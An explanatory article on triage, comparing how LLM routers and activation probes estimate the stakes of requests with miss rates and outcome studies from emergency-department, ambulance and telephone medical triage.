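In that test, the four weakest of the 16 coding systems played the cheap model and the four strongest played the expensive one. He and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the 75 tasks to escalate:

| Tasks escalated | High-stakes tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest, judged from the systems' actual results | 6.8% | 5.4% |
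| Random | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Hardest, predicted from the report | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| Highest stakes, rated by Claude | 36.9% | 17.4% |
| Highest stakes, rated by Qwen | 51.1% | 18.4% |
| Highest stakes, from the reference labels | 58.5% | 18.7% |
| Highest stakes (rated by Qwen) times actual gain | 50.6% | 27.4% |

Using Qwen's ratings to choose which tasks to escalate raised success on high-stakes tasks from 19.4% to 51.1% at no extra cost. The total number of tasks solved hardly changed, because stakes were nearly unrelated to the gain from escalation. The strong systems solved more of the high-stakes tasks and fewer of the others. They would have solved only 58.5% of the high-stakes tasks even if every one had been escalated.

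He and colleagues also calculated a weighted loss, in which failing a high-stakes task counts as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0. Their main result is that routing by Qwen's ratings cut this loss by 21.8% compared with escalating the hardest tasks. However, that baseline could not reduce the loss, because all 16 systems had failed the same 76 tasks and all 75 escalations went to tasks in that group. Compared with random escalation, the reduction was about 9%. The methods ranked in the same order when a high-stakes failure counted ten times as much as a low-stakes one.

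The advantage over random choice shrank to about 3% on the 140 database tasks, a third of which were high-stakes. It disappeared with the DeepSeek judge's labels. That judge labelled most of the database tasks high-stakes, which leaves a triager few low-stakes tasks to separate out.

A second experiment tested whether the benefit depended on having stronger systems to call. A single agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 got either one attempt at a task or eight, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests. Giving the extra attempts to the tasks the triager rated highest cut the weighted loss by about 10% compared with choosing tasks at random.

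The stakes-times-gain rule (bottom row of the table) solved one and a half times as many tasks as routing by stakes alone, with almost the same success on the high-stakes ones. But the rule used gains that He and colleagues calculated from the systems' actual results, which a real triager would not have. When they asked two language models to predict the gain using only the report, the predictions had almost no correlation with the real gains. A trained predictor had an AUROC of 0.49 for identifying which tasks would benefit, no better than guessing. On these tasks, a cheap model could estimate the stakes but not the gain.

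Assessing a first attempt helped somewhat. When the agent's first attempt had failed, another model's assessment of it predicted with an AUROC of 0.65 whether further attempts would succeed. A cascade could therefore rate the stakes at the start and estimate the gain after the cheap model had tried.

### When difficulty is the better guide

Competition mathematics gave the opposite result. The stronger model solved 82% of the problems and the cheaper one 65%, and the gain was largest on the harder problems, so escalating by difficulty worked well. He and colleagues assigned dollar stakes to the problems, unrelated to difficulty, and varied the ratio between the highest and lowest. These were the results of escalating by stakes rather than difficulty:

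| Highest stakes compared with lowest | Change in loss from using stakes |
|---|---|
| Equal | 28.3% more |
| 3 times | 18.4% more |
| 10 times | 6.5% more |
| 30 times | 3.2% less |
| 100 times | 11.5% less |
| 1,000 times | 20.2% less |

The better choice changes when the spread in stakes is somewhere between 10 and 30 times. The triager here was told the stakes, so a real one that had to estimate them would probably need a wider spread to make up for its mistakes.

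Escalating by stakes did less well in a live run, in which 300 finance and mathematics questions arrived one at a time. Escalating by difficulty cut the loss by 32.7% compared with random escalation, while escalating by stakes cut it by 18.8%, even though the stakes ranged from $10,000 to $10 million. The comparison isn't quite even, because the difficulty router called the expensive model on 25% of questions and the stakes router on 19%. On the finance questions, the stronger models were hardly better than the cheap one, so escalating those questions could do little to reduce the loss.

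### Stakes that the request doesn't show

Bug reports rarely mention who will use the software. He et al. asked two models to rate the severity of 100 of the tasks, from 0 to 100, in four settings, and also gave the models the correct fixes.

| Where the software runs | Average severity, DeepSeek | Average severity, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A personal hobby project | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| An internal business tool with human review | 26.2 | 28.4 |
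| A payment-processing service | 50.6 | 34.2 |
| A safety-critical industrial control system | 64.7 | 42.5 |

The setting changed how the models ranked the tasks by severity, as well as their average ratings. Only 36% of the tasks that DeepSeek rated in the most severe quarter for the hobby project were also in its most severe quarter for the industrial system. For GPT-4o, the overlap was 52%.

Even a highly capable triager can't determine which of these orders is right from the request alone. An operator often can, and can easily add a sentence describing the setting. With that sentence, routing by the triager's ratings beat random choice in every setting. A company that serves the public through a general chatbot can't provide such a sentence, because the same question about a pump controller might come from a student or from the engineer on duty.

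### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for high stakes in conversations rather than coding tasks. They counted a conversation as high-stakes if its text suggested that the model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences. This category is much broader than malicious requests and would include, for example, requests for medical or investment advice.

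They built a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model. Their best design works as follows:

1. The model processes the conversation as usual. At layer 31 of its 80 layers, the program copies out the list of numbers that the model has computed for each token.
2. The probe multiplies each token's numbers by one set of learned weights, which gives every token a score.
3. A second set of learned weights determines how much each token counts. The probe takes the weighted average of the scores and converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

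A simpler probe that read only the last token did badly, probably because the evidence for high stakes is spread through a conversation.

GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its early examples relied too much on particular words to signal danger, so a probe trained on them could have learned the vocabulary instead of the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues therefore had it invent situations first, then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting program could classify too easily. One of the remaining low-stakes messages is a rant about friends who are starving in agony because nobody will choose a restaurant.

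The test conversations came from six existing collections, including medical notes, mental health discussions and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The probe's average AUROC was similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters instructed or trained to do the same job. Larger language models did better. The probe used about a millionth of the computation.

The activations require no extra computation only because the operator is already running the 70-billion-parameter model to answer the user. This suits a safety monitor, which decides which conversations need a second look. A router meant to avoid running the large model would have to put its probe on a small one. McKenzie and colleagues also tested probes on models with 8 and 27 billion parameters and found that these probes too performed comparably to medium-sized language models.

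With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations raised a false alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Because the probe would miss more than half, McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend using such a probe alone where a false alarm would affect the user. They suggest using it as a first filter with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%. At that rate it catches many more high-stakes conversations, but the second stage would have to check at least a fifth of the low-stakes ones.

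### What the test conversations leave out

Half the conversations in each test set were high-stakes. Balancing a set like this changes neither sensitivity nor the false-positive rate, but it makes the flags look much more reliable than they would be in use. The table applies the probe's 43% and 1% to 10,000 conversations:

| High-stakes conversations in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
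|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, as in the tests | 2,150 | 2,850 | 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 43 | 57 | 99 | 30% |
| 10 | 4.3 on average | 5.7 on average | about 100 | 4% |

Removing ambiguous cases is a bigger problem, because it changes the two rates themselves. GPT-4o scored the stakes of every conversation from 1 to 10, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded those that scored 4 to 7 or that GPT-4o was unsure about. They did this to get reliable labels, and their own labels for a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's. But real users also send ambiguous conversations, and those are the ones a triager is most likely to get wrong.

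Suppose that 800 of 1,000 harmless conversations are clearly harmless and 200 are borderline. If the probe flags 1% of the clear ones and 20% of the borderline ones, it raises 48 false alarms, a rate of 4.8%. Without the borderline cases, the measured rate would be 1%. Leaving out borderline cases also overstates sensitivity if the probe misses more of the borderline dangerous conversations than of the obvious ones. Nobody can work out the real size of the effect from the filtered test sets.

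Small test sets also make the 1% threshold hard to place. One collection of medical dialogues had 86 test conversations, 43 of them low-stakes, and 1% of 43 is less than one conversation.

Operators can partly correct for the difference between test data and real traffic. Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used improved the probe significantly, and with more, it outperformed Llama 3.3 70B instructed to do the same job. However, half of the added conversations were high-stakes, and finding high-stakes conversations in real traffic takes a lot of labelling.

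### A cascade that reviews the middle

McKenzie and colleagues then combined the probe with a language model. The probe scores every conversation, and the system sends only those nearest the median score to the language model, on the assumption that the probe's scores are least certain there. Each of these conversations gets the average of the probe's and the language model's scores, and the rest keep the probe's score.

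Combining the probe with a language model worked better than using either alone at a range of budgets. The combination helped even when the language model was small and did worse than the probe by itself, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

But the language model can correct the probe's mistakes only in the conversations it reads. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations and the budget allows the language model to read 200 of them. It reads those the probe ranks 401st to 600th. If a dangerous conversation sounds routine and the probe ranks it 50th from the bottom, the language model doesn't read it and its low score stands. The operator would have to pay for about 900 readings to reach it. A larger budget would therefore correct the probe's most confident mistakes last.

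Reviewing the conversations around the median also makes sense only because the test sets were balanced. When half the conversations are high-stakes, the boundary between them and the rest falls near the middle of the ranking. If only 10 in 1,000 were high-stakes, the middle 200 that the language model reviewed would be almost entirely harmless. The difficult decisions would be near the top, where a good probe would put most of the 10. McKenzie and colleagues found that selecting around the median gave more consistent results than selecting from the top or bottom, but they tested this on balanced data. An operator with real traffic would do better to centre the review on the score at which the system raises an alarm, although the language model would still not read the low-scoring conversations.

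### Stakes in commercial routers

Most commercial routers don't try to estimate stakes. TrueFoundry, which sells one, sorts requests into simple, medium and complex, and puts lookups and simple rewrites in the tier meant for the cheapest model. A request to reword the dosage instructions on a medicine label would probably go to that tier.

The Auto Router that Cloudflare launched on 30 September 2026 is an exception, because stakes are one of the four things its classifier scores. InfoQ reported that, on Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. A success rate counts every failure equally, so this result isn't evidence that the stakes score works. Such evidence would have to include the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate for detecting high-stakes requests.

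The practitioners' doubts about long sessions are reasonable, because a user can authorise dangerous work with a message as bland as "Yes, go ahead". LiteLLM's remedy of showing the classifier the earlier messages works only if the classifier is a language model, because its cheaper rule-based scorer cannot use them. An operator could also keep a session from returning to a cheaper model once any message has scored high, but that wouldn't help if the classifier never detected the danger.

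Another approach is to attach the check to the action instead of the request. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that a router should consider how severe a failure would be as well as how likely, and that escalation should remain possible after the cheap model has answered. In their customer-support example, the assistant may explain a refund but cannot issue it without a separate check. This rule doesn't depend on a cheap model noticing danger in the wording of a message, and it applies equally throughout a long session.

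The weighted loss from He and colleagues treats one corrupted database as equal to two wrong return values, so a router could accept a corrupted database to avoid three wrong return values. Abbas and colleagues instead propose putting a price only on harms where the price can be defended, such as a refund issued by mistake. For other harms, such as a severe clinical error, the operator would set a maximum probability and reject any system that exceeded it, however much money it saved. Checking that a system stays below such a limit still requires a good estimate of how often it misses serious cases. Rules about actions don't cover every harm, because a chatbot can also cause harm through what it writes, such as telling someone that their chest pain is nothing to worry about.

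## Hospital and ambulance records of how often triage misses serious cases

Some of the best counts of how often triage misses serious cases come from emergency departments. More than 70% of US emergency departments use the *Emergency Severity Index* (ESI), in which a nurse gives each new patient a level from 1 to 5 based on vital signs, a few questions and their own judgement.

| Level | Type of patient |
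|---|---|
| 1 | Needs life-saving treatment immediately |
| 2 | Could be in serious danger, is newly confused, or is in severe pain or distress |
| 3 | Can wait, and will probably need two or more kinds of test or treatment |
| 4 | Can wait, and will probably need one kind |
| 5 | Can wait, and will probably need none |

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters most. Staff should see level 2 patients within 10 minutes, but the ESI handbook sets no time limit for levels 3 to 5 (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025, *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*). Level 3 patients often wait for hours (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018, *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*).

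Suppose a 59-year-old woman walks in and says she felt dizzy at lunch and has vomited twice. Her pulse and blood pressure are normal, and she answers questions clearly. She doesn't need life-saving treatment, so she isn't level 1. The nurse then considers whether she could be in serious danger, and decides she probably has food poisoning. She will need a blood test and a drip, which count as two kinds of test or treatment, so the nurse gives her level 3 and she waits. If an artery in her brain is leaking, the nurse has undertriaged her.

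### Two miss rates from 5.3 million visits

In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) checked nurses' triage decisions for 5,315,176 adult visits from 2016 to 2020 at the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health-care organisation. There were too many visits to review by hand, so five emergency physicians and three nurses wrote rules that a computer could apply to the hospital records. For example, level 3 was not urgent enough if the patient went on to need a critical treatment, such as a breathing tube or certain emergency drugs. It was too urgent if the patient needed fewer than two kinds of test or treatment. Clinicians reviewed 200 random records without seeing the computer's results, and agreed with those results in 96% of cases.

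By these rules, the nurses overtriaged 28.9% of visits and undertriaged 3.3%. But their sensitivity for critically ill patients was only 65.9%, meaning that about a third of the patients who needed a critical treatment were given level 3, 4 or 5. These included people with strokes that needed urgent clot-dissolving drugs and people in septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The same nurses' miss rate can be given as 3.3%, which sounds safe, or as one third, which sounds dangerous. The table scales the cohort down to 10,000 visits. Its counts are approximate, calculated from the published sensitivity, the false-positive rate of 16.6% and the number of patients at each level.

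| | Level 1 or 2 | Level 3, 4 or 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill | 205 | 105 | 310 |
| Not critically ill | 1,610 | 8,080 | 9,690 |

The 105 missed patients are 34% of the critically ill but about 1% of all visits. The 3.3% figure represents 330 undertriaged visits, most of them less serious. Besides those 105, they include about 25 patients who needed life-saving treatment within the hour and got level 2 instead of level 1. The other 200 or so mostly needed more tests than the nurse expected, such as a level 4 patient who had both an X-ray and a blood test.

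Like accuracy, an undertriage rate calculated over all visits can make a triager who catches no critical cases look good. A nurse who gave every patient level 3 would miss every critically ill person, but by the study's rules would undertriage only about 3.1% of visits, compared with 3.3% for the real nurses.

The miss rate also depends on how ill a patient must be to count as a serious case. Among patients who needed a life-saving treatment within an hour of arrival, the nurses assigned 14% to level 3 or a less urgent level, so they recognised the most urgent cases more often. But they assigned another 47% to level 2, so the miss rate is 61% if only level 1 counts as correct.

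Some of these misses may not have been mistakes. About a fifth of the most serious ones were level 3 patients who later needed concentrated glucose for low blood sugar, and some may have become ill only while they waited. But the records may also overstate the nurses' accuracy. Hinson and colleagues point out that a triage level influences which tests physicians order and whom they admit. A patient whom the nurse wrongly labels as urgent may get extra tests, which make the label look right.

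Other studies of the ESI found higher sensitivity. Wandl and colleagues pooled past studies and found that the ESI flagged about 82% of patients who soon died and the same share of those who went to intensive care. Individual studies ranged from 46% to 100%. Most covered a single hospital, and death and intensive care are narrower outcomes than Kaiser's list of critical treatments.

The Kaiser nurses used version 4 of the ESI. Version 5, released in 2023, explains levels 1 and 2 in more detail and adds a section on bias. Sax and colleagues called for studies of whether the new version has made triage more accurate.

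### Patients whom nurses missed more often

Some groups at Kaiser had a higher risk of undertriage than others, even after the researchers adjusted for vital signs and other differences:

| Group | Compared with | Risk of undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | White women | 41% higher |
| Patients in intensive care within the past month | Patients who were not | 37% higher |
| Patients taking insulin or a sulfonylurea (a diabetes drug) | Patients taking neither | 30% higher |
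| Patients with many other illnesses | Patients with few | 22% higher |
| Black patients | White patients | 18% higher |
| Patients who were not Kaiser members | Members | 15% higher |
| Patients who came by ambulance | Patients who came another way | 9% higher |
| Women | Men | 19% lower |
| Patients aged 80 or over | Patients aged 18 to 29 | 34% lower |

Patients from poorer neighbourhoods and those who came at night or at the weekend also had a slightly higher risk of undertriage. The hospital mattered more than most of these characteristics, since the rate at the worst hospital was three times that at the best. Sax and colleagues suggest that the computer could alert the nurse to facts already in the patient's record, such as insulin use.

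The lower risk for older patients is surprising because Hinson and colleagues found the opposite in Brazil. They compared the urgency level a nurse gave each patient with the level a physician assigned after treatment, and patients over 70 were more likely than young adults to have been given too low a level by the nurse.

*Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026), a study of 418,025 visits to a Boston hospital, suggests how both results could be right. Nguyen counted patients as critically ill if they died in hospital or reached intensive care within 24 hours.

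| | Aged 18 to 64 | Aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by critically ill patients | 3.9% | 12.7% |
| Critically ill patients given level 3, 4 or 5 | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Missed patients per 100 visits | 0.55 | 1.42 |

The nurses were less likely to miss a critically ill patient over 80 than a younger one. But critical illness was so much more common among the older patients that those at level 3 were still 3.5 times as likely to be critically ill as younger patients at that level. The Brazilian study compared patients at the same level, which may explain why it found more undertriage among older people.

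Nurses also miss people whose symptoms don't match their illness. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,929 Kaiser patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Had the typical symptom | Given level 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| STEMI, a severe type of heart attack | 79% (chest pain) | 16% |
| Aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery | 48% (chest pain) | 30% |
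| Subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain | 46% (headache) | 39% |

Nurses most often missed the diagnoses whose typical symptom was least often present. Three diagnoses are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if nurses rely on the complaint a patient reports.

### Ambulance crews and the 5% target

Ambulance crews make a similar decision about injured patients. They can drive to a trauma centre, a hospital with the specialists to treat the worst injuries, or to an ordinary hospital that may be much closer. In many places the crew's report also determines whether a *trauma team* of surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses is waiting when the patient arrives. Crews base their decision on blood pressure, consciousness, visible injuries and the type of accident.

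Researchers judge these decisions afterwards, usually with the *Injury Severity Score*. Hospital staff rate each injury from 1 to 6, square the worst rating in each of the three most badly injured parts of the body, and add the results. A head injury rated 4 and a broken wrist rated 2 give 16 + 4 = 20. A score of 16 or more usually counts as severe. The crew can't calculate the score at the roadside because many ratings depend on scans.

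The American College of Surgeons recommends that crews undertriage at most 5% of severely injured patients and accept overtriaging 25% to 35% of the others, according to Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*. Accepting that much overtriage reflects a judgement that missing a severe injury is much worse than making an unnecessary trip.

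Few services come close to the 5% target. *Mortality of trauma patients treated at trauma centers compared to non-trauma centers* (Candefjord, Asker and Caragounis, 2020) reports undertriage of around 20% to 60% in US and European studies. Norway's target is also below 5%, but *The Norwegian national trauma registry* (Ringdal, Holm and Røise, 2025) reports that 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24.0%) arrived in 2023 without a trauma team to meet them.

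Counting the serious cases that triage missed takes effort, because there is no trauma team record when nobody called the team. Norwegian hospitals have to search their admissions for severely injured patients who came in without a trauma team call. Ringdal and colleagues report that 28 of the 38 hospitals do this systematically and three don't do it at all.

### How definitions change the miss rate

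Much of the variation between published rates comes from how researchers define a miss. Düsing, Hagebusch and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*, followed 3,754 injured patients at 12 trauma centres in Germany and Switzerland. Bakidou and colleagues used 29,709 Norwegian records from 2017 to 2022. In both cases the same records give very different rates:

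| Records | What counts as a miss | Divided by | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Switzerland | Severe injury, no trauma team | Everyone who got no trauma team | 1.4% |
| Germany and Switzerland | Severe injury, no trauma team | Everyone with a severe injury | 15.3% |
| Germany and Switzerland | Needed major treatment, no trauma team | Everyone who needed major treatment | 35.9% |
| Norway | Severe injury, no trauma team | Everyone with a severe injury | 15.5% |
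| Norway | Severe injury, not taken to a trauma centre | Everyone with a severe injury | 53.3% |

The top two rows describe the same 40 patients. The 1.4% comes from applying an older formula to the study's counts, and it would easily meet the 5% target. Düsing and colleagues reject that formula because it divides by thousands of people with minor injuries, who could not have been undertriaged. The third row uses a list of signs that a patient needed the team, such as ventilation or intensive care, instead of the injury score. Three times as many patients qualified, many of them with low injury scores.

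Overtriage figures vary in the same way. In the Norwegian records, 31.6% of patients without severe injuries went to a trauma centre (the false-positive rate), and 85.4% of the patients whom trauma teams met had no severe injury (the share of alarms that were false).

The 53.3% in the bottom row overstates the crews' errors. Norway has only four trauma centres, and the registry doesn't record where an accident happened or what the crew thought of the patient. A crew may have recognised a severe injury and still chosen a hospital 20 minutes away over a trauma centre three hours away. In Sweden, Candefjord and colleagues report that the odds of going to a trauma centre fall by 5% with every extra kilometre.

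Triage in Norway did not necessarily get worse when the recorded miss rate rose from 15.5% in 2017–2022 to 24.0% in 2023. The earlier figure covers only adults brought by ambulance straight from the scene, and the registry had not yet checked which hospitals were searching for missed patients.

### Old people who fall

The typical patient an ambulance crew misses is an old person who has fallen at home. In Norway, 38 undertriaged patients died in 2023, and 37 of them had been hurt in a low-energy fall, such as a fall from standing. All but two were over 64. These counts don't show that better triage would have saved them, since frail people often die of such injuries wherever they are treated.

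These patients rarely look like emergencies. In the German and Swiss study, the severely injured patients who got no trauma team had a median age of 80, compared with 55 for those who got one. None of the patients without a team had dangerously low blood pressure, and more than 40% of them had a brain injury and no other major injury.

Poncet, Carron and colleagues (2024), in *Prehospital undertriage of older injured patients in western Switzerland*, found a similar profile in ambulance records. They identified 274 patients aged 75 or over whose signs at the scene indicated a high risk of death. Only 68 went to the trauma centre's resuscitation room with a trauma team. Of the 206 whom the crews missed, 57% were fully or almost fully alert, compared with 21% of the 68 who went there. The missed patients were also more likely to be women and to have fallen.

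Triage rules that ambulance crews learned from car crashes and stabbings no longer fit most severe injuries. In England and Wales, low-energy falls caused 53.6% of the most severe cases in the national registry in 2019, according to *Comparative analysis of the characteristics, care pathways, and outcomes*. *Optimising prehospital trauma triage for older adults* explains that paramedics often assume such falls cause only minor injuries.

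Ambulance crews who treat an old person's fall as minor are usually right, which makes the problem hard to fix. If they treated every such fall as a possible severe injury, they would miss fewer patients but could overwhelm the trauma centres. Sending everyone over 55 to a major centre has been shown to increase overtriage (sending patients there who don't need it). One study cited in the same review suggests that calling a trauma team for patients over 70 would mean fewer missed cases without many more false alarms.

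Following the existing rules more strictly wouldn't help either. Düsing and colleagues calculated that German crews would have missed 23% of severely injured patients if they had followed the national guidelines exactly. The crews, who also used their own judgement, missed 15.3%.

### A computer model for ambulance crews

To test whether machine learning could do better, Bakidou and colleagues trained a model on 47,357 Swedish records. The model estimates the chance of a severe injury from facts such as age, vital signs, type of accident and injured body parts. Its AUROC on the Norwegian records was 0.83.

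| Method | Severely injured patients not sent to a trauma centre | Other patients sent to a trauma centre |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 56.0% | 30.6% |
| Model, set to miss 5% | 5.0% | 61.0% |
| Model, set to overtriage 35% | 16.8% | 35.0% |
| Trauma centre if either the first model setting or current practice chose it | 2.7% | about 72% |

The model could meet either of the American College of Surgeons' targets but not both at once. (The 56.0% differs from the earlier 53.3% because this test used a slightly different injury score.)

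The paper also reports that combining the model with current practice would cut undertriage to 2.7% and overtriage to 19.7%, which would meet both targets. However, this counts a patient as correctly triaged whenever either the model or current practice was right. Someone would have to know each time which of the two to believe, like the oracle router in the benchmark tests. A crew could follow the rule in the bottom row of the table, which keeps undertriage at 2.7%, but the paper's figures imply that it would send about 72% of the less injured patients to trauma centres.

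The comparison with current practice is also biased towards the model. The model's choices don't account for distance, which real crews have to consider. The model used data on which parts of the body were injured. Paramedics could in principle record this, but hospital staff coded it later from the patients' records, when they knew more than the crew did.

### Triage by telephone

England's NHS 111 telephone line is the closest human parallel to putting a cheap model in front of an expensive one. Call handlers without clinical training work through questions on a screen. They pass about half of calls to a clinician, usually a nurse, who rings the patient back and makes a fresh decision. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) linked 98,946 of these calls to hospital records.

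| | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Calls rated as needing care within two hours | 71% | 20% |
| Patients admitted to hospital within a day who got this rating | 82% | 45% |
| Patients not admitted who got this rating | 70% | 18% |

The call handlers caught far more of the patients who ended up in hospital than the clinicians did, but by rating most calls as urgent. They gave the two-hour rating to 82% of the patients who were admitted and 70% of those who weren't. Their ratings therefore barely separated the two groups, while the clinicians were much better at telling them apart.

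The clinicians' 45% understates their performance, because a patient can safely wait longer than two hours and still need a hospital bed. With the cut-off at six hours, the clinicians caught 81.5% of admitted patients and the call handlers caught 94.1%. The clinicians had told the other 18.6% that they could wait longer. These misses made up only 1.5% of all calls, and Sexton and colleagues describe them as infrequent. Most of these patients went home within a day, and a few had come in for planned treatment.

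The study can't show how often call handlers miss serious cases altogether, because it includes only calls they passed on. NHS 111 tells about 15% of callers to look after themselves. In an earlier study that Sexton and colleagues cite, 11% of callers who got this advice went to an emergency department within two days, most of them with urgent needs.

Whether triage missed a serious case depended more on which clinician rang back than on anything about the patient. The odds of undertriaging a patient who was later admitted were about 16 times higher for clinicians near the top of the range than for those near the bottom, even though all of them used the same software. Misses were also more common in calls shorter than five minutes and in calls between midnight and 6 a.m.

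People with less specialised training were more cautious in Switzerland as well. *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage* examined 556 children who came to hospital after a telephone consultation. Doctors who weren't children's specialists overtriaged 18.6% of them, compared with 13.7% for paediatricians and 8.3% for children's nurses, but they undertriaged fewer. These verdicts were uncertain, as hospital staff judged that 45 children had been undertriaged and an expert panel later agreed about only 21.

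In other European studies, telephone triage nurses underestimated the urgency of 10% to 19% of cases, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022). Some of its authors worked for companies that sell digital triage tools. A 2026 review, *Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare*, finds that nurse-led services with good protocols don't appear to increase deaths or hospital admissions, though most of the evidence is observational.

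As in emergency departments, the figures are much worse for the patients at greatest risk than for patients overall. Nguyen and colleagues cite a systematic review that judged out-of-hours telephone triage safe for 97% of all patients and 89% of those with urgent problems. In studies of high-risk patients, it was safe for 46%.

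## Outcome studies of what missed cases and false alarms cost

Taken at face value, death rates from two studies of injured patients suggest that undertriage saves lives. Candefjord and colleagues examined 29,864 patient records in Sweden and found that 4.6% of patients at trauma centres died within 30 days, compared with 3.4% at other hospitals. *Direct transport vs secondary transfer to level I trauma centers* (Hamada, Delhaye and colleagues, 2019) covers road-crash victims in the Paris region. It reports that 7% of those whom ambulances took straight to a trauma centre died, compared with 2% of those who went to another hospital first and moved to a trauma centre later.

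The likelier explanation is that ambulance crews are fairly good at triage. They take the worst injured to trauma centres, so patients there are more likely to die however good the care is. Raw death rates can also mislead in the other direction, making undertriage look deadlier than it is, because many of the patients crews miss are old and frail.

### How weighting and matching work

In this invented example, 500 patients have severe injuries and 500 have moderate ones. In both groups, the trauma centre cuts the death rate by a third.

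| | Trauma centre | Local hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Severe injuries | 80 of 400 die (20%) | 30 of 100 die (30%) |
| Moderate injuries | 2 of 100 die (2%) | 12 of 400 die (3%) |
| All patients | 82 of 500 die (16.4%) | 42 of 500 die (8.4%) |

The trauma centre's overall death rate is almost double the local hospital's, because it has four times as many severe cases.

*Weighting* corrects this by making each hospital's patients represent all 1,000. The local hospital treated one in five of the severe patients, so each counts five times, and four in five of the moderate patients, so each counts 1.25 times. This gives the local hospital 150 + 15 = 165 deaths per 1,000 patients. The same calculation gives the trauma centre 100 + 10 = 110, which is a third fewer.

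*Matching* pairs each missed patient with a correctly triaged patient who was about equally likely to be missed. Researchers estimate that likelihood from age, vital signs, injuries and other recorded facts. They compare deaths between the two groups, leaving out patients without a close match. Neither method can correct for something nobody recorded, such as a doctor's impression that a patient was about to die.

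### Survival at trauma centres

Candefjord and colleagues adjusted for such differences with a statistical model that included age, injuries, level of consciousness and journey time. After adjustment, the odds of death were 41% lower at trauma centres than at other hospitals. The benefit grew with the Injury Severity Score:

| Injury Severity Score | Patients | Odds of death at a trauma centre, relative to other hospitals |
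|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 20,470 | 0.81 (could be chance) |
| 9 or more | 9,394 | 0.54 |
| 16 or more | 3,968 | 0.44 |
| 25 or more | 1,812 | 0.28 |
| 50 or more | 242 | 0.04 |

The bottom figure is very uncertain. It rose to 0.28 when the researchers filled in missing data with typical values, which let them include more patients. Even so, patients with the worst injuries seem to benefit most from specialist care, whereas a stronger model often does little better on the hardest benchmark questions.

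Other results from the same model suggest that the adjustment was incomplete. The odds of death were about half as high for patients who travelled for 45 to 90 minutes as for those who travelled for less than 20 minutes, but a longer journey doesn't itself improve survival. The researchers suggest that crews chose long journeys for patients who could tolerate them. The registry also leaves out anyone who died on the way. The same kind of selection could have affected the comparison between hospitals.

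### When a hospital sends a missed patient on

When an ambulance crew mistakenly takes a severely injured patient to a local hospital, that hospital can still transfer the patient to a trauma centre. Waalwijk, Lokerman and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of inter-hospital transfers on mortality in severely injured patients*, studied 1,065 severely injured Dutch patients whom ambulances had first taken to lower-level centres. Doctors later transferred 322 of them to a top-level centre.

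| | Transferred | Stayed | Relative risk, raw | Relative risk, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 24 hours | 10 of 322 (3.1%) | 27 of 743 (3.6%) | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Died within 30 days | 39 of 322 (12.1%) | 115 of 743 (15.5%) | 0.78 | 0.65 |

A relative risk of 0.65 means that transferred patients were 35% less likely to die. Weighting made the benefit look larger mainly because the transferred patients had worse injuries. About 44% of them had an injury score of 25 or more, compared with 22% of those who stayed. They were also younger, with a median age of 58 rather than 70, and adjusting for age alone would make the benefit look smaller.

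Part of the 24-hour result must come from how the study sorted patients. Transferred patients took a median of about 250 minutes to reach the top-level centre, so someone who died in the second hour could hardly ever count as transferred, even if a doctor had already ordered the ambulance. When Waalwijk and colleagues left out the six patients who died in the first hospital's emergency department, the relative risk rose only from 0.26 to 0.30. But that analysis still included patients who died within hours in an operating theatre or on a ward, and those whom doctors considered too unstable to move. Only ten transferred patients died, so a few such cases would change the result a great deal.

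Early deaths explain much less of the 30-day result. Among patients who survived the first 24 hours, 29 of the 312 who were transferred died (9.3%), compared with 88 of the 716 who stayed (12.3%). The raw relative risk is 0.76, almost the same as the 0.78 for all patients. Doctors may still have picked patients who were likely to recover. *Primary admission and secondary transfer of trauma patients*, another Dutch study, points out that hospitals often transfer people because they are getting worse. If that happened here, it would hide some of the benefit of transfer.

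It is also plausible that transfers save lives, because only the top-level centres could provide brain surgery around the clock. Of the transferred patients, 40 had an operation to open the skull. Among patients with brain injuries, transfer was associated with a 34% lower risk of death within 30 days. The study had too few deaths among patients with severe chest injuries to show whether transfer was associated with a lower risk for them.

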